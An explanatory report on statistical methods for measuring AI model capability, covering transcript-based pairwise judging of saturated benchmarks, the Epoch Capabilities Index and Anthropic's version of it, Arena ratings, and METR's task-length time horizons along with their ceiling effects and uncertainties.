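Calibration also becomes less accurate over time. Li and colleagues calibrated an item bank for ARC on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested it on 322 later ones. The average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. It rose much less, to 0.091, when they held out one family of models with an unusual design. An error of 0.126 is still small, but the later models were of the same general kind as the earlier ones. Leaked questions could cause larger errors. If a new model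 has memorized an item that used to be hard, using the old difficulty estimate overstates the model's ability.

Adaptive results are also harder to audit, because different models answer mostly different questions. In ATLAS, any two models' tests shared only 11% to 23% of their items. Outsiders therefore can't compare models question by question, which is one of the best ways to tell close models apart. Checking a score also requires the item parameters, so if the question bank is private, as Zheng and colleagues' is, only its owners can check it.

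Strong models would also skip most of the easy questions. This makes sense for measuring ability, but Zheng and colleagues warn that a language model can answer complex medical questions correctly and still miss basic ones that matter for safety. They recommend adding a core set of safety questions that every model must answer.

### Using transcripts of solved tasks

A right answer counts the same whether a model found it directly or after several wrong turns. The transcript, a full record of the model's reasoning, messages and use of software tools, shows which happened. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether transcripts can reveal a model's ability after it has solved every problem on a benchmark.

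The researchers simulated saturation with past models. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest models in the earlier group, the reference models, had all solved it. The researchers then collected transcripts of the new models' correct answers on up to 100 saturated items. They used the remaining, harder items to measure each new model's true ability with IRT, and kept those results hidden from the prediction methods.

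The science and mathematics tests used question sets such as GPQA Diamond, competition problems and parts of Humanity's Last Exam. The coding and cybersecurity tests used longer tasks in which a model works with software tools. The main experiment had 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. It included only models with downloadable weights because many commercial developers hide their models' reasoning.

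The study compared four ways of estimating ability from transcripts. The baseline used only scores. Because every answer in the sample was correct, the scores could not distinguish the new models, so the baseline gave each of them the average ability of the reference models.

| Method | What it uses | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only baseline | Average ability of the reference models | 1.37 |
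| Text features | Counts such as length, hedging words and tool calls | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | A numerical summary of each transcript's text | 1.01 |
| Absolute scoring | An AI judge rates one transcript from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | An AI judge picks the more capable of two models | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging had 5.3 times less squared error than the baseline, which reduced the typical error from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. It was the only method that beat the baseline significantly when the researchers also accounted for the uncertainty of its predictions.

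In pairwise judging, one of the three strongest reference models compares two correct solutions to the same task, in both orders, and judges which came from the more capable model. The judge's choices between reference models, whose abilities are known, show how strongly it responds to a difference in ability. Suppose a gap of one unit normally gives log-odds of 0.55 in favour of the better model. If the judge picks a new model over a reference model 75% of the time, the log-odds are 1.1, so the new model is estimated to be two units above the reference model. The method averages these estimates over many opponents and benchmarks, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

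One physics question from GPQA Diamond shows how comparing answers directly can help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b recalled a standard result and answered in a few lines. GLM-5.2, a stronger Chinese model, derived the result in about three times as much text. The judge picked GLM-5.2 whichever answer came first, but gave both a 6 when rating them separately. It also missed a mistake in GLM-5.2's derivation, which gave the sum of two squared values as 1 instead of 2. The judge had rewarded a proof without checking that it was right, so developers could probably raise their models' ratings by training them to include proofs.

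Hiding the reasoning from the judge made its errors three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity and science. Hiding the tool use quadrupled the error in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding. In a separate coding test with the reasoning hidden for all models, pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six commercial models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Pairwise judging was also by far the most expensive method, at $55 to $105 for each half-year of models, compared with $2 to $7 for absolute scoring. Using more transcripts didn't always improve the result, because it doesn't correct a judge's consistent bias.

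### How strong the evidence is

The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. In the study's overall capability estimates, its models' average coding ability rose by 1.2 units between early and late 2025 and by 1.0 in the next half-year. A forecast that simply repeated the first gain would have come within 0.2 units of the early-2026 average and removed most of the baseline's error in coding, without using any transcripts.

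The judges need to separate new models from one another as well as notice that they have improved. In coding, they did this for the models of late 2025, which varied widely. Pairwise judging had a squared error of 0.17, compared with about 0.6 for predicting the group's true average for every model. The early-2026 models were much closer together, and pairwise judging did no better than predicting their average (0.11 compared with about 0.1). (These comparisons are rough, because the study scored its predictions against abilities measured only on the hard items.) The results therefore don't show that judges can rank nearly equal models, which they would need to do if frontier models are nearly tied.

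The definition of saturation matters too. An item counted as saturated once three reference models had solved it, although weaker models might still fail it. The researchers repeated the analysis using only items that every reference and target model had solved. Across the four domains, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's error. It was 19% in coding, 40% in cybersecurity, 81% in mathematics and 118% in science, where the judges did worse than the baseline. Pairwise judging probably works better on the longer coding and cybersecurity tasks because two models can reach the same result in very different ways.

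The performance of pairwise judging also varied over time. In ten science and mathematics tests going back to early 2024, it failed to beat the baseline four times, in mathematics for early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026, and in science for late 2024.

### Measuring a new kind of model

Pairwise judging failed worst in early 2025, when the first reasoning models entered the study. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and they were much better at mathematics than their predecessors. The judge placed the five reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, with a squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the three non-reasoning target models.

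If the underestimate is 2.5 units, a model predicted to have a 10% chance of success on a task with a discrimination of 1 would actually have a 57% chance. A company or government relying on that prediction could wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

The long reasoning text may have confused the judge, an older model called Llama 3.3, but removing that text reduced the error only to 3.37. The text-feature method did far worse, with an average error of 578 across all eight mathematics targets, presumably because the new models' transcripts were unlike anything in its reference data.

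Higher ability alone doesn't seem to explain the failure. In the main experiment, the error of pairwise judging did not grow as the new models moved further beyond the best reference model, but it did grow with distance in time from the reference models. For the science models of early 2026, the error was 0.25 with reference models from the previous half-year and 10.39 with models from 2023. Errors also grew with distance in time when the researchers predicted older models from newer ones. The judges seem to be less accurate on unfamiliar models, whether stronger or weaker than the familiar ones.

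The usual checks would not have given much warning. The study estimates each method's reliability by leaving out one reference model at a time and predicting its ability from the others. If all the reference models are of the old kind, a method can pass this check and still fail on the new kind. Adaptive testing has a similar weakness, because its item difficulties come from earlier models, and different items may be hard for a new kind of model. Person-fit statistics, which *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses to audit results, can help. They flag a model whose pattern of right and wrong answers is unlikely under the fitted curves, such as one that passes hard items and fails easy ones. They would not flag a new model that gets everything right.

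Pairwise judging became accurate again once the first reasoning models were used as references. In mathematics, its error fell from 3.97 in early 2025 to 0.27 in late 2025. Those models could serve as references only because the researchers had measured their abilities on problems that were still hard for them. A saturated test can help to place later models, but researchers still need some unsolved tasks to measure the first models of a new kind.

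## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale

No single benchmark can track the progress of AI models for long. But item response theory can link an easy test to a harder one using the results of models tested on both, and a chain of such links can put many tests and models on one scale.

### Linking tests through the models they share

Suppose four models have taken some of three benchmarks, and a dash means that nobody ran the test.

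| Model | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | – |
| B | 73% | 27% | – |
| C | – | 73% | 27% |
| D | – | – | 73% |

If every test follows the simple logistic curve and the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, Model A's 50% on the easy test gives it an ability of 0, and B's 73% gives it an ability of 1 logit. B scores only 27% on the middle test, so that test is one logit above B, at 2. C's 73% on the middle test puts C at 3, and its 27% on the hard test puts that test at 4. D's 73% on the hard test puts D at 5.

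A and D never took the same test, yet the chain places them five logits apart. It also predicts their missing scores, 99.3% for D on the easy test and 1.8% for A on the hard one, so neither test alone would measure the distance between them well. Averaging each model's available scores would be much worse, since A, B and C would all get 50%.

Suppose a fifth model, E, scores 95% on the hard test, which puts it at about 7. This estimate is shaky, because scoring two percentage points higher or lower would move it to 7.5 or 6.6. Then somebody writes a fourth, harder test, on which D scores 27% and E scores 73%. D's score places the new test at 6, and E's score confirms that E is at 7. A two-point change in E's score now moves its estimate by only 0.1 logits. The new test extends the scale upward without moving the older models. This works only if the testers also run the new test on a model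 like D, which the older tests have already measured.

In a chain, an error in one link moves everything above it. B alone connects the easy and middle tests. If B were bad at the middle test's subject and scored 12% instead of 27%, the test would seem one logit harder, and C, D and the hard test would all move up by one logit. A single shared model is also not enough to determine how steep a test's curve is. B's 27% fits both a difficulty of 2 with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 1.5 with a slope of 2, and the second would put C at 2 instead of 3. With many shared models at different levels, the quirks of individual models tend to average out and the slopes can be measured.

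### How Epoch AI builds its index

The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one capability score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which uses the two-parameter formula from item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of a single item:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues used total scores because many developers don't publish results for individual questions. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even though the questions would be the same.

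The first version covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with scores for 1,324 model-benchmark pairs, about a fifth of those possible. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. To set the scale's zero and unit, they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60, and GPT-5's was 2.65.

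They also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about equally well. Under the S-curve, a rise from 90% to 98% represents about five times as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 58%, whereas under the straight line the two gains are equal. The existing scores are therefore weak evidence of how far apart two models near a ceiling are, and only harder tests can determine the distance.

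Epoch AI has since switched the index to a Bayesian fitting method, according to its *Methodology*. This gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best value. Each benchmark has its own noise level, which shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. The fit uses no information about release dates, companies or computing power, so the method does not assume that the scores rise steadily over time.

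The last step converts the results to a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. These anchors are arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI refits everything together when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

The effect of an ECI point on a model's score depends on the benchmark. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A five-point ECI lead multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. Scores on ARC-AGI also approach the ceiling at a lower ECI. A model with an ECI of 160 should score about 96% on ARC-AGI and 76% on WeirdML.

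### The benchmarks in the index

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, and takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, including Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierCode. For the other 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, it relies on developers' own reports. The older tests provide almost no information about today's leading models, but they help to place the models of 2023 on the scale, and those models help to place later tests. The list also includes time horizons from the evaluator METR, which measure the length of task a model can complete, so the ECI and METR's results are not fully independent.

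Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts the scores for guessing and for known errors. On a test with four options per question, a raw score of 70% becomes 60%, because guessing alone would earn 25%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers, so the highest possible raw score is 57%, and a raw score of 40% becomes 70%.

If a model has several settings, such as different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI takes the best score on each benchmark. This shows the model's best performance, but luck can inflate the result. If four settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the best of the four will be about 3 points too high on average. A company whose models are tested at more settings therefore has a small advantage.

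### What the margins of error cover

Epoch AI publishes a 90% credible interval with each score, a range that has a 90% probability of containing the model's true position if the assumptions behind the fit are right. The two anchor models have no interval because the conversion sets them at exactly 130 and 150. Every other interval describes a position relative to those two, so uncertainty about the real distance between the anchors widens the intervals of models far above GPT-5.

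Two models' intervals can overlap even when one model is probably better. If the index overestimates the difficulty of a benchmark that both took, both scores will be too high, but the gap between them may hardly change. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) gives direct comparison of models as one reason for changing the method. The fit produces thousands of plausible sets of values for all models at once, and the share of sets in which one model scores higher than another estimates the probability that it is better.

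Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses an earlier dataset, gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval extends almost twice as far above the score as below it, as one would expect if the benchmarks of late 2025 had too few hard tests for a model near the top of their range.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, in the system card (a model's testing and safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI starts from Epoch AI's code and uses about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, but most of its hundreds of benchmarks are internal.

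Outsiders can't run Anthropic's internal benchmarks, and other companies' models have rarely been tested on them. Only a few models and tests connect the internal results with the public ones, so Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. If that connection is off by two points, the scores of Anthropic's newest models could all shift by that much relative to other companies' models, even if the differences among Anthropic's newest models are right.

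The two indexes also treat settings differently. Anthropic counts each configuration of a model as a separate model and follows the one with the highest score. Epoch AI's score for a model can combine the best result from one setting on a coding test with the best result from another on a mathematics test, though no user gets both at once. Anthropic also calculates error bars differently from Epoch AI. It fitted its index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range that held 95% of the results. This range shows how much the results depend on which of Anthropic's benchmarks are included, but it can't reveal a bias that most of them share.

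For older models, the two approaches agree quite well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares Anthropic's index with pretraining loss, and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists some of the values. The middle column below shows Ho and colleagues' original estimates converted to a scale on which the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

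| Model | Ho and colleagues, converted | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 129.0 | 127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 133.8 | 133 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.8 | 140 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 149 |

The largest difference is about two points, which is small next to the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 on the AECI. But it would matter when comparing today's leading models, some of which are only two points apart on Epoch AI's index. Scores for newer models could differ more, because they depend more on tests that only one of the two indexes includes. Anthropic published the first AECI scores only as a chart, so an independent statistician read the values off it for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

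### Averages of benchmark scores

A weighted average such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. The arithmetic is easy to follow, and a model's score doesn't change when other models are added. The weights can also reflect what buyers need. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law and finance. Each index weights capabilities by how often they come up in that field's real tasks.

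However, an average of benchmark scores is still limited by each benchmark's ceiling. FrontierCode can contribute at most 15 points to a model's Intelligence Index score. If C, D and E in the example above all took the first three tests, their averages would be 65%, 89% and 98%. Progress would seem to slow and the leaders would seem to converge, because the average rises by 24 points from C to D and only 9 from D to E, even though both steps are two logits.

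The usual remedy is to replace the easy tests, as Artificial Analysis did in October 2026, but this changes what the score means. Gemini 4 Argon's score fell from 53 to 50, although the model had not become any worse. Comparing models across versions of the test set requires running the old models on the new tests or the new models on the old ones. A linked scale also needs some models to take both old and new tests, but not all of them. It can keep its old tests without harm because a saturated test barely affects the leaders' scores.

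### Ratings from head-to-head votes

Arena's ratings don't need an answer key, so they have no obvious ceiling. The statistical method behind such ratings is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Chess Elo ratings use the same curve but are updated after each game, while a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once. As before, two models that were never matched directly can still be compared if both have been matched against a third. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used Arena ratings as a general capability scale for this reason. It predicted future ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from those ratings.

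The scale has no maximum, but the gaps between models shrink when voters can't tell good answers apart. For example, the better of two models might win 90% of the votes on hard questions but only about half on easy ones, where both give excellent answers and voters choose at random.

| Share of questions hard enough to matter | Votes for the better model | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 382 |
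| 50% | 70% | 147 |
| 20% | 58% | 56 |
| 10% | 54% | 28 |

If people keep asking the same kinds of questions while models improve, fewer questions will separate the best models and their ratings will converge. The 22-point spread among the top four companies on Arena in March 2026 is consistent with two equally good models, but also with a large difference that shows on only 8% of questions. More votes would make the 22-point figure more precise but wouldn't help to choose between these explanations.

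Harder questions and more expert voters would help. Ho and colleagues mention SciArena, where people vote on answers to questions about the scientific literature. But collecting votes takes more resources than reusing published benchmark scores, and votes don't show how difficult the questions were. Epoch AI leaves rating-style results out of its index because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

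### Can one number describe a model?

Like an ability estimate for a single benchmark, an index score can hide a model's strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to examine this. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

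The first component captured about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. The second component had positive weights on tests of office work and computer use, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on video understanding (−0.35), visual physics (−0.28) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). Its five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and its five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

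The evidence for this second component was borderline. Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores from the results of similar models, which can make related models look more alike than they are. But later data support the pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the software advantage had persisted across most generations of Claude, while the weakness in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

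These results come from separate indexes for mathematics and software, which are the most practical reply to the objection. Each index applies the same method to a subset of benchmarks, so a mathematics score of 160 means that a model does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. The separate indexes can reverse the general ranking of two models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra has a general score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 164, but on software GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. The general score would mislead a company choosing a programming assistant.

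The reason one dimension explains so much is less clear. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers invest in all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but only in the deep world would a high ECI help much in predicting performance on a skill nobody had trained for. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's heavy investment in coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

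People are even harder to place on a single scale. Most solve abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI almost perfectly but score near chance on GPQA's science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. A single score can't capture both patterns, so *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four skill scores to compare models with people. A single score works better for comparing AI models with each other, because their strengths are more alike. On benchmarks with results for more than 40 models, Ho and colleagues' single score explained an average of 81% of the variation in results.

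### When companies train for the tests

Companies choose their training data partly to do well on popular benchmarks, which are also the ones most likely to have enough results for an index. Ho and colleagues tested whether training for these benchmarks inflates the scores. They took benchmarks from 2024 or later and split them by whether a major laboratory had ever reported a result on them, assuming that laboratories train for the benchmarks they report. The models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Random splits of the same benchmarks gave a difference at least that large about 22% of the time, so the result could easily be due to chance.

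The test doesn't rule out a problem. A difference of 0.12 units is almost as large as GPT-5's 0.14-unit lead over o3 on the same scale. A laboratory can also train for skills that help on both groups of benchmarks. And an average over all models can't show whether some companies gain more than others, which would change the gaps between their models. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index makes these models look closer to the leaders than they are.

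Developers may also report only their best results. Epoch AI's own tests and the independent leaderboards limit this problem because they include poor results as well as good ones.

A capability scale can keep models in nearly the same order while the distances between them change, so a stable ranking is little reassurance when measuring a gap or a rate of progress. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar scale to track how quickly AI is getting cheaper for a given level of quality. The main estimate was that the price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data barely changed the order of the models, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the estimated rate by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the estimated fall.

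### A few hard tests at the top

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* called the index "saturation-proof" at its launch. The scale has no highest value, but the measurements can still saturate. In an example from *A benchmark is a sensor*, based on a simplified version of the index, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4.

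The second margin is probably too wide, because the example assumes noise of about four percentage points at every score. If the noise shrinks near the ceiling, as Epoch AI's current method assumes, the margin would be about 1.7. That is still more than twice the margin at a score of 50%, and almost as large as GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1.

Combining hundreds of benchmarks doesn't solve the problem of ceiling effects. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were below Claude Mythos Preview's capability level, so few of them helped to determine its score. It named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest source of uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could emphasize or hide the model's strengths. When only a few tests are informative, a model that happens to be good at one of them can gain several points.

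Ho and colleagues think their index overestimated the difficulty of the newest hard benchmarks, because almost every model scored near the floor on them. The first model to do well on such a benchmark would then get too high a score, which would fall as results from other models came in. A new leader's index score is therefore more provisional than that of a model in the middle of the scale.

Epoch AI's rules exclude the most uncertain cases. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so one that scored above 90% on every test would get no ECI until someone wrote harder tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests using problems that nobody has solved, such as the open problems in FrontierMath. By definition, these can't be too easy for today's models, but an index can't measure how much harder one is than another until several models have solved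 some of them.

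## Measuring models by the length of task they can complete

People can often solve tasks that no AI model can, and the time they take is a rough measure of difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses these times to measure a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

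### From human working time to a horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks. The 66 shortest take a person 30 seconds or less and are single steps in a programmer's work, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours and cover software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. One of these, rated at 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, and write a program that does it. The last seven are research problems in machine learning, rated at eight hours each. A program scores every task.

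METR measured how long the tasks take by timing skilled people, most of them contractors with about five years' experience. On the longer tasks, these people worked in the same environment as the models. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours. The study used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human result.

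Each model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The table shows the resulting success rates for models with three different horizons.

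| Length of task | Horizon of 1 hour | Horizon of 16 hours | Horizon of 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 94% | 98.5% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 80% | 94% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 50% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 1.5% | 20% | 50% |

The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts an 80% chance of success. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, so when β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Across all the models, the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, and both doubled at almost the same rate.

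A company that needs a task done reliably might prefer a 99% horizon. On a curve like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, that horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work on its own. AI agents, which are models with tools for carrying out multi-step tasks, are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon might need only 20 minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

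### Item response theory with the difficulty fixed in advance

The time horizon formula is the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with ln h as the model's ability and ln t as the task's difficulty. The main difference is that the difficulty comes from human working times rather than AI results. The steepness of the curve also varies by model, whereas in the usual two-parameter formula it varies by task.

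Fixing the difficulty of tasks in advance gives each task a place on the scale before any model has solved it. It also lets testers fit each model separately, so adding a new model does not change the scores of the others, whereas it can on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Task length is also easier to interpret than a percentage or a logit. A score of 70% means little unless the reader knows what was on the test, and the zero of a logit scale is arbitrary. People can picture the kind of work that takes two hours, and doubling a model's horizon means that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take people twice as long.

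Two models can rank differently at 50% and 80% because their curves differ in steepness. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. A model with a 50% horizon of an hour and a half and a β of 2 has an 80% horizon of 45 minutes, so it is the better choice for someone who needs reliability.

This measure depends on human time being a good guide to how difficult tasks are for AI models. It is a good guide on average. In the original study, the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. It is much less precise for a single model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours, but its success rate on individual tasks of about that length was often far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed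 results on the rest.

Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using item response theory to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of about an hour, so the trend for those years probably overstates their progress. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since then, which has all been above 30 minutes.

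Task lengths also depend on whose time is measured. METR's contractors were skilled but new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues gave them some real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor an hour might therefore take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. The models' performance was consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

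### When the long tasks ran out

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249). Although the scale has no maximum, the tasks in any suite only go up to a certain length, and the models were already completing about half of the tasks in this one.

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its estimates, with more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer.

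| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5's horizon (95% interval) | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5's horizon (95% interval) | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

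The extra tasks considerably narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, but they also changed the trend. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so progress since 2023 looked faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The estimated doubling time fell by a fifth even though the models had not changed, mainly because the suite had different tasks and, to a small extent, because of new testing software and which models METR re-estimated.

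The larger suite was soon "nearly saturated", as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) put it. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

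A simplified case shows why the interval becomes so wide. Suppose the suite's 31 longest tasks each take 16 hours, and β is 1. A model that solves 28 of them has odds of 28 to 3, which puts its horizon at 149 hours. One more failure would lower its horizon to 108 hours. The same ceiling effect makes log-odds unstable near 100%, but a result in hours can look more exact than it is.

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

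### The November 2026 update

METR replaced the earlier measurements with results on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked, reported in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and METR estimates that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so reaching 27 hours by November 2026 implies a doubling roughly every four months, close to METR's estimate.

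The new results are lower than the old ones would suggest. If the horizon had been 12 hours in February and then doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached about 68 hours by November. The new tasks may be harder for AI than old ones of the same length, or Claude Opus 4.6's estimate may have been too high. The same growth from 5.3 hours, the bottom of that estimate's interval, gives 30 hours, which is close to the new result. Plotting old and new estimates on one line would therefore be unreliable without re-measuring some of the same models on both sets of tasks.

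Kinniment and colleagues also compared models directly with skilled people, and the models usually matched or beat them on METR's coding and optimization tasks. The goal of an optimization task is the best possible result, such as the fastest program, so its scores can still separate models after they have all passed a human standard. The ordinary time horizon discards this information because it converts each result to a success or a failure. For the eight-hour research problems in the original suite, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours, so two models that beat it got the same credit however far apart their scores were.

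METR relied on one such task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to judge a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The task is named after a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mainly on the basis of this task and information from Anthropic, the model's developer, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers in its summary of the tests. This evidence may be enough to show that a gap exists, but it is a narrow basis for measuring its size.

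The update also includes tasks that a program can't score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, METR's employees considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, which is possible because a design can get better without yet being useful.

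### Why hard tasks are scarce

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people complete each task would take 3,200 hours, more human time than METR used for its whole original study, and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

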